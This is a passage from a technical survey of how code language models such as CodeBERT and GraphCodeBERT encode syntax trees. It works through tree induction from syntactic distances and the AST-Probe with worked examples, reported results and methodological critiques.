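Even perfect alignment would show only where a head gets its information, not what it passes on or whether later layers use it. Information can also be present even when alignment is poor. In `f(a) + b`, a head in one layer could pass information from the closing bracket to the opening one, and a head in the next layer could pass it on to `f`. The hidden state of `f` would then contain information about the closing bracket without any strong weight between the two. Thresholds also discard the many small weights, which may matter in combination. Wan and colleagues instead use whole attention distributions to build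 trees.

Finding out what a head does requires changing it and observing the model's output. Zhao and Du masked the eight heads most strongly linked to variable definitions, which made both models worse at filling in missing variables than masking eight random heads did. *Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models in Syntactic Code Completion* (2025) identifies several heads that are important for closing brackets. One of them promotes two closing brackets even when the code needs three or four. An alignment score could not reveal this mistake, because it doesn't depend on what the head adds to the prediction.

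## Building trees without training on trees

A probe trained on correct trees may learn to parse by itself, as an experiment on English suggests. In *Are Pre-trained Language Models Aware of Phrases?*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2020) trained one linear layer to build phrase trees from the hidden states of XLNet, an English transformer. The layer's best F1 was 65.1, and it still reached 41.2 when trained on a copy of XLNet with random weights.

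Kim and colleagues also had a method that needs no training on trees. It scored 40.1 on the real XLNet and about 20 on the random copy, while trees drawn at random scored 18.1. Training on correct trees therefore added about 21 points for the random network and 25 for the real one, so most of the gain probably came from the layer learning to parse. (The comparison is rough, because the 40.1 comes from attention weights and the trained layer reads hidden states.)

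Wan and colleagues applied this untrained method, called tree induction, to CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT. The experimenter chooses only a layer, an attention head and a distance formula. If Wan and colleagues tried every combination, they had 336 to choose from per model. By comparison, a structural probe with 128 rows has 98,304 adjustable numbers.

### Syntactic distance

Tree induction uses a number called the syntactic distance for each pair of adjacent tokens. *Neural Language Modeling by Jointly Learning Syntax and Lexicon* (2017) introduced the idea for a model that inferred the structure of English sentences while learning to predict words. *Straight to the Tree* (Shen, Lin and colleagues, 2018) then defined the distance exactly and used it in a parser trained on correct trees.

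For each pair of neighbours, take the lowest node of the tree that contains both, and let *h* be its height, the number of edges down to its deepest leaf. The numbers *d* are valid syntactic distances if they rank the pairs in the same order as the heights do:

```
sign(d_i − d_j) = sign(h_i − h_j)     for all gaps i and j
```

A snippet of six tokens has five gaps, so it needs five numbers, where the structural probe predicts fifteen.

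The definition works most simply for binary trees, in which every non-leaf node has two children. The AST of `f(a) + b` has two nodes with three children, so it needs some extra nodes first. Shen, Lin and colleagues split off the leftmost child and group the others. The top node then has the children `f(a)` and `+ b`, and the argument list has the children `(` and `a )`. The heights in this binary tree are:

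| Gap between | `f` and `(` | `(` and `a` | `a` and `)` | `)` and `+` | `+` and `b` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

A greedy top-down algorithm turns the five numbers back into the tree by splitting at the largest one, then doing the same on each side:

1. The largest distance is 4, so the first split separates `f(a)` from `+ b`.
2. Within `f(a)`, the largest is 3, which separates `f` from `(a)`.
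3. Within `(a)`, the largest is 2, which separates `(` from `a )`.
4. The pieces `a )` and `+ b` have two tokens each and split into single tokens.

Only the ranking of the distances matters, so 30, 8, 7, 31 and 7 give the same tree. The algorithm doesn't even need the full ranking, because the distance between `+` and `b` could be anything below 4 without changing the tree.

The greedy algorithm cannot undo an early mistake, however. If a model gives the gap between `(` and `a` a distance of 5 and gets the other four distances right, the first split cuts the call in two. Li, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Heads-up! Unsupervised Constituency Parsing via Self-Attention Heads*, criticise the algorithm for this reason and prefer chart parsing, which gives every possible span a score, such as the average distance between all the tokens inside it, and finds the tree with the lowest total. Wan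 and colleagues used the greedy algorithm.

### What a perfect ranking can score

Even without mistakes, the algorithm can't return the AST. The tree it builds for `f(a) + b` has five spans of more than one token:

| Span | In the AST? |
|---|---|
| `f(a) + b` | yes |
| `f(a)` | yes |
| `(a)` | yes |
| `a )` | no |
| `+ b` | no |

Precision is 3/5 and recall is 1, so the F1 is 0.75 even if labels don't count. With the wrong first split from the example above, only the whole expression would match, and the F1 would drop to 0.25.

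A binary tree over *n* tokens has *n* − 1 spans of two or more tokens. If the AST has *N* distinct spans of this kind, the highest F1 a binary tree can reach is 2*N* / (*N* + *n* − 1), which falls as AST nodes have more children. For example, an argument list of 21 tokens is one constituent in the AST but becomes 20 spans in a binary tree.

The trained parser of Shen, Lin and colleagues avoids the problem by also predicting labels. It gives the surplus spans a special empty label and then deletes those spans. Tree induction has no labels, so the surplus spans stay in the tree and count as errors.

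### Getting the distances from a model

Wan and colleagues took distances from two sources. The first is the hidden states of the two neighbouring tokens, *r* and *s*. The second is their attention distributions, *P* and *Q*, meaning all the weights that a head gives to the snippet's tokens when it updates each of the two. The four formulas are:

```
L1(r, s)  = Σ |r_k − s_k|
L2(r, s)  = √( Σ (r_k − s_k)² )

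Hellinger(P, Q)      = √( Σ (√p_k − √q_k)² ) / √2
Jensen-Shannon(P, Q) = √( (KL(P‖M) + KL(Q‖M)) / 2 ),   M = (P + Q) / 2
```

L2 is the ordinary straight-line distance, and L1 adds up the absolute differences in each dimension. The Jensen-Shannon formula compares each distribution with the average of the two, using KL(*A*‖*B*) = Σ *A* log(*A*/*B*), a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another.

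The alignment scores measured whether one token attends strongly to another. Under the attention formulas, two neighbouring tokens are close if they attend to the same places, whether or not they attend to each other. Suppose a head splits the attention weight of `a` equally between the two brackets, and does the same for `)`. The Hellinger distance between `a` and `)` is then 0. If the head puts all the weight of `+` on `b`, the distance between `)` and `+` is 1, the maximum, and the algorithm splits between those two tokens first.

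Kim and colleagues got the idea from plots of attention weights, where words in the same phrase often had similar rows. Wan and colleagues saw similar blocks in the attention weights of CodeBERT's layer 5, for example around the tokens of `if exit_code is not None`.

### Results for Python

The simplest baselines ignore the code and always build a tree of the same shape. A right-branching tree splits off the first token, then the second, and so on to the end. A left-branching tree does the same starting from the last token, and a balanced tree splits each piece in the middle. Wan and colleagues also built some baseline trees by splitting at random and others from the embeddings that enter CodeBERT's first layer.

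The table gives their overall F1, multiplied by 100, and the percentages for six types of node:

| Method | F1 | Parameters | Attribute | Argument | List | Assignment | Statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 16.93 | 20.3 | 30.8 | 32.2 | 24.3 | 13.0 | 16.0 |
| Balanced | 16.79 | 0.5 | 32.6 | 30.9 | 25.5 | 14.3 | 15.9 |
| Left-branching | 18.49 | 23.3 | 43.3 | 51.0 | 26.8 | 5.8 | 14.5 |
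| Right-branching | 26.36 | 44.1 | 43.2 | 37.9 | 34.2 | 8.3 | 22.7 |
| Embeddings only | 19.13 | 11.7 | 25.5 | 53.9 | 27.6 | 18.7 | 21.9 |
| CodeBERT | 45.37 | 41.0 | 66.7 | 88.4 | 56.9 | 70.5 | 66.1 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 51.34 | 96.0 | 75.5 | 67.8 | 80.9 | 72.9 | 64.0 |
| CodeBERT, with bias | 50.18 | 67.4 | 67.9 | 76.8 | 71.6 | 56.1 | 62.9 |
| GraphCodeBERT, with bias | 54.80 | 74.7 | 72.1 | 84.2 | 73.7 | 76.1 | 72.7 |

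Right-branching is the best of the baselines. The longest part of a complete Python function usually comes last, since the body follows the header, and this favours right-branching trees. Right-branching would do badly on `f(a) + b`, where it finds only the whole expression and left-branching also finds `f(a)`.

CodeBERT beats the right-branching baseline by 19 points and GraphCodeBERT beats it by 25. On English, where right-branching trees scored 39.4, only one of the eight models that Kim and colleagues tested did better, by 0.7 points. This is not good evidence that code models learn more syntax than English ones, because the two studies scored their trees differently and treated punctuation differently. Kim and colleagues removed all punctuation from their sentences, whereas the code kept its brackets and commas, which mark many of the boundaries that the algorithm has to find.

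Wan and colleagues call the figures for node types F1 scores, but they are probably recall, which Kim and colleagues report in the same place. An induced tree has no labels, so a wrong span can't count against any particular type. This would explain why most of the figures for the two models are well above the overall F1, which the surplus binary spans lower.

Assignments and statements are the best evidence that the models contribute something. No baseline finds more than 23% of either, and both models find at least 64%. The 88.4% for arguments is less impressive, since embeddings alone and left-branching trees each find more than half of them. For parameter lists, CodeBERT does slightly worse than right-branching trees, while GraphCodeBERT finds nearly all of them. GraphCodeBERT's result comes from head 10 of layer 8 alone, and CodeBERT's comes from the average of all the heads in layer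 8, so the difference may be due to one specialised head rather than to training on data flow.

### Adding a right-branching bias

In the last two rows of the table, Wan and colleagues increased the distances near the start of the snippet, which makes the algorithm split there earlier and pushes the tree towards right-branching. They took the formula from Kim and colleagues, who write it as follows, with *m* for the number of gaps:

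```
new d_i = d_i + λ · average(d) · (1 − (i − 1)/(m − 1))
```

The first gap gets the full addition, the last gets nothing, and the others fall evenly in between. The constant λ, which was 1 for code and 1.5 for English, sets the strength of the bias. The formula that Wan and colleagues print has (*i* − 1) in the denominator, which is probably a misprint. It divides by zero at the first gap and adds slightly more to later gaps than to earlier ones, the opposite of what they describe.

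For `f(a) + b`, the five distances average 2.2. With λ = 1, the additions are 2.2, 1.65, 1.1, 0.55 and 0, which give new distances of 5.2, 3.65, 2.1, 4.55 and 1. The first split then separates `f` from everything else, so the tree no longer groups `f(a)` as a call. The bias lowers the F1 from 0.75 to 0.5, so it can reduce the score of a model that already ranks the distances correctly.

The two code models instead gained 4.8 and 3.5 points, and Wan and colleagues concluded that the models do not capture the right-branching tendency of ASTs well. Kim and colleagues drew the same conclusion from the English models, which gained up to ten points.

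With the bias, CodeBERT's score for assignments fell from 70.5% to 56.1%. Wan and colleagues suggest this is because assignments do not branch to the right, but GraphCodeBERT's score for assignments rose. The rows also differ in more than the bias, because Wan and colleagues report the best layer, head and formula for each one. GraphCodeBERT's best result with the bias came from the average of the heads in layer 9 instead of head 10 in layer 8. GraphCodeBERT's drop on parameter lists, from 96.0% to 74.7%, could easily come from that switch.

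### Why attention did better than hidden states

All four results for the code models come from attention distributions. Wan and colleagues say that the attention formulas did better than L1 and L2 on hidden states but don't give the hidden-state scores. In English, attention gave the best result without the bias for seven of the eight models.

Kim and colleagues suggest that hidden states contain much besides phrase structure. Hernández López and colleagues make the same point about the code results and criticise Wan and colleagues for measuring distances over all 768 dimensions. Their own AST-Probe performed best with a subspace of 64 to 128 dimensions and got worse with many more.

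This explanation is plausible. Neighbouring tokens in code, such as a name and a bracket, are nearly always different, so much of the distance between their hidden states may reflect which tokens they are. That part of the distance is about the same between `f` and `(`, where the tree separates a function's name from its arguments, as between `a` and `(` in a snippet where the tree has no boundary between them. Attention distributions describe only where each token attends, so the token's identity affects them less directly.

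The trained layer on XLNet also supports the explanation. Using only hidden states, it scored 24 points higher than the same layer on random weights, so hidden states can contain much phrase structure that L1 and L2 don't detect. A low tree-induction score is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks syntax.

It also makes the baseline of 19.13 for embeddings less useful. There are no attention weights below the first layer, so Wan and colleagues could only compare vectors there. The increase from 19.13 to CodeBERT's 45.37 therefore reflects two changes, from embeddings to layer 8 and from vectors to attention. The missing score for hidden states in layer 8 would separate their effects.

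### Objections to the score

Hernández López and colleagues also object that Wan and colleagues compare trees of different kinds, unlabelled binary trees and ASTs. This mismatch makes the absolute scores hard to interpret, since nobody has reported what a perfect ranking would score on these functions. It matters less for comparing methods, because the baselines also produce binary trees with exactly as many spans, so they face the same limit.

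The other objection is that the score is partly random. Wan and colleagues reduce each non-leaf node to a pair of leaves, and in their example they choose one of the two leaves at random from three candidates. The `call` node in `f(a) + b` would become `f` paired with `(`, `a` or `)`. If they choose separately for each tree, an induced tree with exactly the right node would match only one time in three. A right-branching tree would match one time in five, even though it first separates `f` from the other five tokens, which is the wrong span for the call.

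The two trees may not be built with separate random choices, though. If they were, GraphCodeBERT could hardly have found 96% of parameter lists, because chance would make most lists with several parameters fail to match. Either the two trees share the random choice, or the figures for node types come from a different calculation. Wan and colleagues also don't explain how a node with three children becomes a pair. The random choice gives CodeBERT no obvious advantage over the baselines, so it is unlikely to account for a 19-point lead, but it would affect smaller differences, such as those between CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT.

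Another problem is how Wan and colleagues chose the layer, head and formula. They report the best performance on the test set and don't mention a validation set, a separate group of snippets for making such choices. Kim and colleagues used one, but Li and colleagues argue that even this isn't fully unsupervised, because the validation set consists of hundreds of sentences with correct trees. They add that an ordinary parser trained on a few such sentences can beat all the unsupervised ones. Their own method ranks the heads without any correct trees. It scores each head by how readily its attention groups tokens into a hierarchy, then combines the best heads. Without a validation set, it did much better on English than earlier methods.

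Choosing the best of 336 combinations on the test set must raise the score somewhat, but probably not by 19 points. A head that attends equally to every token makes every distance 0. If the algorithm breaks ties by taking the first distance, as many implementations do, it builds a right-branching tree, which scores 26.36. A search could find such a head in a model with no knowledge of syntax, but none of the fixed shapes scores close to 45.

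A stricter control would run the same search on CodeBERT's architecture with random weights. Wan and colleagues did not run this control or test RoBERTa. Kim and colleagues did test random weights, but they averaged those results over several runs and formulas, while they picked the best combination for each trained model, so their 20-point gap for XLNet is also slightly too large.

### Later attempts

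Zhang, Li and Jin built a different kind of tree from the same two models in *What does Transformer learn about source code?* (2022). For each pair of tokens, they took the largest attention weight from any of the 12 heads in a layer. They then found the maximum spanning tree, the set of links with the greatest total weight that connects all the tokens without forming a loop. This tree links tokens directly and has no constituents, so it can't be scored against an AST in the same way.

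Many of the links in the last layer joined tokens that were far apart in the text but close in the syntax tree, such as `if` and `else`. Further training greatly changed which links appeared. In 1,000 Python functions, the original CodeBERT produced 9 links between `def` and `return`, while a version trained further to summarise Python code produced 122.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the links were useful. They gave them to a second model that looks for a wrongly used variable in a function and picks the right one to replace it:

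| Links given to the second model | Bugs found and repaired |
|---|---|
| Neighbouring tokens only | 72.12% |
| Neighbours and links from CodeBERT | 77.33% |
| Neighbours and links from GraphCodeBERT | 77.81% |
| Links from hand-written rules | 78.18% |

The extracted links gave most of the benefit of the hand-written ones without requiring a parser. However, this result is weak evidence about syntax, because the task depends heavily on data flow and Zhang and colleagues did not compare the extracted links with an equal number of random ones. They also tried a method for recovering English syntax trees from hidden states, but it did not help with code.

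More recent work on tree induction has mostly been on natural language. The method in *Contextual Distortion Reveals Constituency* (2023) changes a sentence in ways based on linguistic tests and measures how much the hidden states change. It needs no training, and the only thing to choose is the layer. Wang and Utiyama train their model in *On Eliciting Syntax from Language Models via Hashing* (2024), but only on raw text. According to *Holographic Neural PCFG for Unsupervised Parsing* (2026), most methods still produce unlabelled trees, including recent ones based on large language models. One of these prompts a language model to paraphrase a sentence and treats word sequences that recur in the paraphrases as likely phrases, so it uses the model's output instead of its hidden states.

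No one seems to have repeated the test of Wan and colleagues on a large code model. Studies of tree structure in larger models have generally used trained probes, as Dawes and colleagues did with a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen. The method should also work on GPT-style models. On English, GPT-2 scored 37.1 and its medium-sized version 39.4, both higher than any version of BERT or RoBERTa that Kim and colleagues tested without the bias.

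## How the AST-Probe reads a labelled tree from a subspace

Tree induction returns an unlabelled binary tree, and even a perfect distance probe does not determine the labels or the top node. Hernández López and colleagues designed the AST-Probe to recover the whole tree, including its labels. They rewrote each syntax tree as three lists, each with one entry per token or per gap between tokens, and trained a small linear probe to predict the lists from a model's hidden states. This encoding comes from Shen, Lin and colleagues, whose English parser predicts similar lists with a much larger recurrent network.

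### From syntax tree to binary tree

The lists require a binary tree, but AST nodes can have any number of children, so three rules deal with the exceptions:

- A non-leaf node whose only child is another non-leaf node merges with that child. In a full parse of `f(a) + b`, a `module` contains only an `expression_statement`, which contains only the `binary_operator`. The three become one node, labelled `module-expression_statement-binary_operator`.
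- A node with three or more children keeps the first, and a new node with the empty label ∅ takes the others. If the new node has more than two children, the rule applies again.
- If a chain of nodes ends in a single token, the chain disappears and its label moves to the token. For example, the statement `break` is a `break_statement` node above one token, so the token gets the unary label `break_statement`.

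Without the two outer nodes, `f(a) + b` has no node with a single child. Only the second rule applies, and it adds two empty nodes:

```
binary_operator
├── call
│   ├── f
│   └── argument_list
│       ├── (
│       └── ∅
│           ├── a
│           └── )
└── ∅
    ├── +
    └── b
```

Splitting off the first child is an arbitrary choice. Shen, Lin and colleagues note that the split could instead follow the model's own predictions during training.

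### From binary tree to three vectors

A binary tree over *n* tokens has *n* − 1 non-leaf nodes, one for each gap between adjacent tokens. Each node's gap falls between its left and right children. The node is the lowest common ancestor of the two tokens beside that gap, the lowest node that contains both.

The vector *d* contains a syntactic distance for each gap, here the height of the matching node. The vector *c* contains the node's label. For the example they are:

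| Gap between | *d* | *c* |
|---|---|---|
| `f` and `(` | 3 | `call` |
| `(` and `a` | 2 | `argument_list` |
| `a` and `)` | 1 | ∅ |
| `)` and `+` | 4 | `binary_operator` |
| `+` and `b` | 1 | ∅ |

The third vector, *u*, has one entry per token and contains the unary labels. Here all six entries are ∅. Hernández López and colleagues give an example where *u* has an entry other than ∅, a block with the statements `selected = element` and `break`. Its vectors are *d* = (2, 1, 3), *c* = (`expression_statement-assignment`, ∅, `block`) and *u* = (∅, ∅, ∅, `break_statement`).

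A proof by Gómez-Rodríguez and Vilares (2018), in *Constituent Parsing as Sequence Labeling*, shows why single-child nodes need separate treatment. For each pair of neighbouring words, they record the number of ancestors the words share and the label of the lowest one. They proved that this determines the whole tree if every non-leaf node has at least two children, because every such node is the lowest common ancestor of some pair of neighbours. A node with one child is never the lowest common ancestor of a pair, so these records miss it. A different set of gap labels wouldn't solve the problem, because a chain of single-child nodes can have any length while the number of gaps is fixed. The AST-Probe merges chains above several tokens and uses *u* for chains above a single token.

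Gómez-Rodríguez and Vilares count from the root down, whereas *d* measures height from the leaves up. In *CoHalLo*, Jia, Sang and colleagues (2025) restate the AST-Probe's encoding but describe *d* as the path length from the root. That definition also works, as long as the algorithm splits at the smallest number instead of the largest.

### Rebuilding the tree

The greedy algorithm from tree induction turns the vectors back into a tree. It splits `f(a) + b` in the same places as before, but each split now creates a node with the label from *c*. The splits at distances 4, 3 and 2 create the `binary_operator`, `call` and `argument_list` nodes, and the two splits at distance 1 create empty nodes. Deleting the empty nodes attaches `a` and `)` to `argument_list`, and `+` and `b` to `binary_operator`.

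The result is the correct AST, with an F1 of 1. Without labels, the best possible score for this expression was 0.75. In other snippets, a last step expands each merged label into its chain of nodes and puts each unary label back above its token.

Two gaps in the example have a distance of 1, but ties like this are harmless. A node is always higher than the nodes below it, so the largest true distance in any piece occurs only once.

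If the probe gets one label wrong, the damage is limited. For example, predicting `argument_list` for the gap between `a` and `)` adds one false constituent and leaves the others intact. A mistake in the order of the distances can be worse because each label stays with its gap. Suppose the probe swaps the first two distances, so that *d* = (2, 3, 1, 4, 1). The algorithm then splits `f(a)` between `(` and `a`, labels it `argument_list`, and labels `f (` as `call`. Only the top node is still correct, and the F1 drops to 1/3 even though every entry in *c* is right.

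### The syntactic subspace

Hernández López and colleagues hypothesise that a model's hidden-state space contains a smaller space, the syntactic subspace, that encodes the AST. They borrowed the term from *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT* (Chi, Hewitt and Manning, 2020), where it refers to the space defined by the structural probe's matrix.

The AST-Probe also learns a matrix *B*, with one row for each dimension of the subspace *S*. Unlike the structural probe's rows, these are meant to be orthonormal, meaning that each has length 1 and is perpendicular to all the others. They then serve as the axes of *S*. Multiplying a hidden state *h* by *B* gives the coordinates of its orthogonal projection, the point in *S* closest to *h*. Every hidden state is the sum of two perpendicular parts:

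```
h = P_S(h) + P_S⊥(h)
```

The first part, which Hernández López and colleagues call the token's syntactic vector, lies in *S*. The second lies in the orthogonal complement of *S*, the set of all vectors perpendicular to *S*.

Chi and colleagues could also speak of a subspace, because an arbitrary matrix keeps some directions and ignores others, but such a matrix can stretch or shrink the directions it keeps. Suppose a matrix with 128 independent rows multiplies 100 of its directions by 0.001. Its subspace has 128 dimensions, but the distances depend almost entirely on the other 28. An orthogonal projection onto *S* keeps directions in *S* at full length and removes those orthogonal to it. The dimension of *S* is therefore more meaningful, and any distance in *S* is a part of the original distance between the hidden states, unmagnified by the probe.

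Limisiewicz and Mareček (2020), in *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes*, had already split the structural probe's matrix into a rotation, which leaves all distances unchanged, and a scaling factor for each dimension. On BERT-large, this version predicted distances in English dependency trees as well as the original, with correlations of 0.842 and 0.843. It was slightly worse at memorising randomly generated trees (0.220 against 0.242), which is an advantage in a probe. The AST-Probe keeps the orthogonal constraint but has no scaling factors, so it has less freedom than either version.

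### Distances, directions and labels

Besides *B*, the probe learns one vector in *S* for each label. The set *C* has a vector for every label that appears in *c*, and *U* has one for every label in *u*. For each gap, the probe subtracts the syntactic vector of the right-hand token from that of the left-hand token. It reads the three lists as follows:

| List | Quantity the probe uses | Requirement |
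|---|---|---|
| *d* | Squared length of the difference | Same order as the heights |
| *c* | Direction of the difference | Highest dot product with the correct vector in *C* |
| *u* | Each syntactic vector itself | Highest dot product with the correct vector in *U* |

An invented layout for `f(a) + b` shows how one set of points can meet all three requirements. Let *S* have five dimensions, and let the vectors for `call`, `argument_list`, `binary_operator` and ∅ in *C* have length 1 and point along the first four axes:

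| Token | `call` axis | `argument_list` axis | `binary_operator` axis | ∅ axis | Fifth axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `f` | 1.73 | 1.41 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| `(` | 0 | 1.41 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| `a` | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| `)` | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| `+` | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| `b` | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The vectors for `f` and `(` differ only on the first axis, by 1.73, so their squared distance is 3 and the difference points exactly towards `call`. The other gaps give squared distances of 2, 1, 4 and 1, each with the correct label. The fifth coordinate is the same for every token, so it cancels out of the differences and can be used to encode *u*. For instance, the vector for an empty unary label could point along the fifth axis and the vector for `break_statement` in the opposite direction.

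The length of a difference does not affect which label scores highest, because doubling the difference doubles its dot product with every label vector. A `binary_operator` node at the top of a long expression can therefore have the same direction as one in a short expression but a greater length, reflecting its height.

Research on natural language gives some support for this layout. Chi and colleagues trained structural probes on Multilingual BERT using only tree distances, yet the differences between linked words formed clusters that largely matched the standard types of grammatical relation. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024), in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, later trained a probe on a similar principle, in which distance shows whether two words are linked and direction shows the type of link. But both studies concern dependency links, which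 often join words that are far apart, whereas the AST-Probe needs the direction between neighbouring tokens to identify a node that may cover hundreds of tokens.

### Training the probe

Training minimises the sum of three losses and a penalty. Below, *s_i* is the syntactic vector of token *i*, *δ_i* is the difference across gap *i*, and *v* is a label vector:

```
L   = L_d + L_c + L_u + λ · ‖BBᵀ − I‖²

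L_d = Σ_{i<j}  max(0, 1 − sign(height_i − height_j) · (‖δ_i‖² − ‖δ_j‖²))

L_c = − Σ_i  log [ exp(δ_i · v_{c_i}) / Σ_{v in C} exp(δ_i · v) ]

L_u = − Σ_i  log [ exp(s_i · v_{u_i}) / Σ_{v in U} exp(s_i · v) ]
```

The ranking loss *L_d* compares every pair of gaps in a snippet. A pair adds nothing if its predicted squared distances are in the right order and at least 1 apart. In the example, the first gap should have a larger distance than the second. Predictions of 7.5 and 6.9 add 0.4 to the loss, reversing them adds 1.6, and predictions of 30 and 8 add nothing. Shen, Lin and colleagues chose this kind of loss over squared error because squared error would penalise 30 and 8 for missing the true heights, even though they give the right tree. A pair with equal heights always adds 1, so it doesn't affect training.

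*L_d* still imposes more constraints than the tree requires. For example, it ranks the gap inside `+ b` below two of the gaps inside `f(a)`, although the algorithm never compares them.

The problem is clearer in longer lists such as `[1, 2, 3]`, where all seven tokens are children of one `list` node. Splitting off the first child each time gives the heights 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the last five belong to empty nodes. The order of those five heights doesn't affect the AST, because the algorithm deletes the empty nodes. But the loss still trains the probe to find distances that shrink from left to right along the list.

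*L_c* and *L_u* are cross-entropy losses, which turn the dot products into probabilities and penalise a low probability for the correct label. Suppose the dot products for a gap are 3 for `call`, 1 for `argument_list` and 0 for ∅, and there are no other labels. The probability of `call` is then 0.84. If `call` is correct, the gap adds 0.17 to the loss, and if ∅ is correct, it adds 3.17. (The published formula for *L_c* pairs each label with the gap one place to the right. This is probably a slip, since the last label would have no gap.)

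The last term keeps the rows of *B* close to orthonormal. *BBᵀ* contains the dot product of every row with itself and with every other row, so it equals the identity matrix *I* exactly when the rows are orthonormal. The penalty is λ times the sum of the squared differences between the entries of *BBᵀ* and *I*. For example, a row of length 2 gives a diagonal entry of 4 instead of 1, which adds 9λ to the loss. The constraint is soft because stretching a row raises the loss but is still allowed.

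Since *B* can hardly stretch the hidden states, the margin of 1 in *L_d* is easier to reach in a model whose hidden states are farther apart. This could slightly affect comparisons between models. The label losses are less sensitive to scale because the label vectors can have any length.

### The size of the probe

For a 128-dimensional subspace of CodeBERT, *B* has 768 × 128 = 98,304 numbers, and each label adds another 128. Merged chains count as separate labels, so `assignment` and `expression_statement-assignment` each have their own vector.

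If the rows are exactly orthonormal, *B* has fewer free parameters than this count suggests. Specifying a 128-dimensional subspace of a 768-dimensional space takes 128 × 640 = 81,920 parameters. The rest of *B* only sets the directions of the axes within *S*, and rotating those axes together with the label vectors doesn't change any predictions.

In the code that Hernández López and colleagues released, a saved probe consists of the basis of *S* and the two sets of label vectors. Each run trains a probe for one layer of one model in one programming language, with the dimension of *S* fixed in advance. The AST-Probe has no layers of its own to combine information from across the snippet, so anything it predicts about a gap has to come from the hidden states of the two tokens beside it. By comparison, the parser of Shen, Lin and colleagues has recurrent layers with 1,200 units in each direction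 and also receives a part-of-speech tag for every word.

### What the design assumes

Using only neighbouring tokens loses no information about the tree, because *d*, *c* and *u* determine it completely. But the probe assumes that the model stores the facts about each node in the two tokens beside its gap.

Some of those facts depend on distant tokens. In `f(a) + b`, the gap between `)` and `+` has height 4. In `f(g(h(x))) + b`, the gap between the same two tokens has height 10, and the difference between their vectors has to be longer than every other difference in the snippet. Attention can bring the necessary information to `)` and `+`, but CodeBERT's training tasks don't require it to be there.

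Labels depend on context too. In the call `f(a)`, the lowest common ancestor of `f` and `(` is the `call` node. In `def f(a):`, `f` is a child of the function definition and `(` is a child of its parameter list, so the gap between them gets the label ∅ after binarisation. The word embeddings of `f` and `(` are identical in both cases, so a probe given only those embeddings must predict the same label for both.

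The probe also relies on the difference between the vectors for *d* and *c*, which is more restrictive than using both vectors in full. In *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models*, Arps, Samih and colleagues (2022) trained linear classifiers on RoBERTa's hidden states to predict the label of the lowest common ancestor of two English words. Accuracy was 84.4% with the two words' vectors joined end to end, 66.5% with the left word's vector alone, and 40.8% with the right word's alone. Joining the vectors also worked significantly better than averaging them.

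Arps and colleagues did not test a classifier on the differences between vectors. A linear classifier on joined vectors can compute any score that depends linearly on their difference, as well as many that do not. The AST-Probe could therefore miss labels that such a classifier would find, which makes a low AST-Probe score weaker evidence about a model than a high one.

Hernández López and colleagues describe the projection onto *S* as containing a token's syntactic information and the complement as containing the rest. The training does not guarantee this division. Training optimizes the subspace for predicting the tree, but no term in the loss involves the complement, so the complement could contain a second copy of the same information. Training another AST-Probe on the complement alone would test whether it does.

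## What the AST-Probe found in five models

Hernández López and colleagues trained the AST-Probe on Python, JavaScript and Go functions from CodeSearchNet, using 20,000 snippets per language for training, 2,000 for validation and 4,000 for testing. They kept only snippets shorter than 512 tokens that tree-sitter could parse without errors, so the results don't cover half-written code, which models in code editors often have to process.

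AST-Probe tested CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT, the encoder of CodeT5, CodeBERTa and RoBERTa. Each probe reads one layer for one language, so covering the models' 54 layers in three languages took 162 probes. The syntactic subspace had 128 dimensions in the main comparison. The two baselines were CodeBERT's embeddings alone and a copy of CodeBERT with random layers.

### Scores by model, language and layer

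The table gives the constituent F1 for Python at each model's best layer:

| Input to the probe | F1 | Gain over random layers |
|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT's embeddings only | 0.357 | |
| CodeBERT with random layers | 0.371 | |
| CodeBERTa | 0.668 | 0.297 |
| RoBERTa | 0.684 | 0.313 |
| CodeT5 encoder | 0.702 | 0.331 |
| CodeBERT | 0.751 | 0.380 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 0.755 | 0.384 |

All five trained models score far above both baselines. GraphCodeBERT scores only 0.004 higher than CodeBERT, so its extra training on data flow seems to add almost nothing to the syntax this probe can recover.

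The lower score for CodeT5 is harder to interpret. Models of its type normalise their vectors at a different point than CodeBERT does, so the distances between its hidden states may be on a different scale, and the probe can hardly rescale them to compensate. Some of the gap between the two models could therefore come from the probe.

The best score was 0.720 in JavaScript and 0.822 in Go. Go's two baselines are also higher than Python's, at 0.459 and 0.469, probably because Go's trees are easier to predict from the tokens. Accounting for the baselines removes most of Go's lead over Python. The best model beats the higher baseline by 0.353 in Go and 0.384 in Python, which is 66% and 61% of the distance from that baseline to a perfect score.

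In the 12-layer models, the best layer was always between 4 and 8. This agrees with the distance probe of Wan and colleagues, which did best at layer 5 of both CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT. The later layers may lose some of the syntax as they turn each vector into a prediction about a token. Or they may keep it in a form that the AST-Probe can't read, for example in each of two neighbouring vectors but not in their difference.

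### What the baselines already achieve

The baselines reach about half of the best score in Python and slightly more than half in Go, although neither was trained to use context. They score this well partly because some constituents are very easy to find. In a Python function, the top node of the binary tree splits `def` from everything after it. A probe that reacts strongly to `def` can therefore put the first split in the right place and label it `module-function_definition`. Expanding that label gives two correct constituents, since the `module` and the `function_definition` both cover the whole snippet.

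The baseline for an F1 of 0.75 is therefore 0.37, not zero. Roughly half of the score reflects what the probe learned about Python's tokens from 20,000 correct trees, plus whatever the embeddings contain.

CodeBERT's trained layers raise the F1 by 0.394 over the embeddings, while random layers raise it by only 0.014. This is good evidence that training shaped the layers. Wan and colleagues had no random-layer control for their distance probe.

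However, the random transformer may be an unusually weak control for this probe. An attention head with small random weights spreads its attention almost evenly, so it adds nearly the same vector to every token in the snippet. This shared vector cancels out when the AST-Probe subtracts one token's vector from the next, so the random layers may give the probe hardly any usable context.

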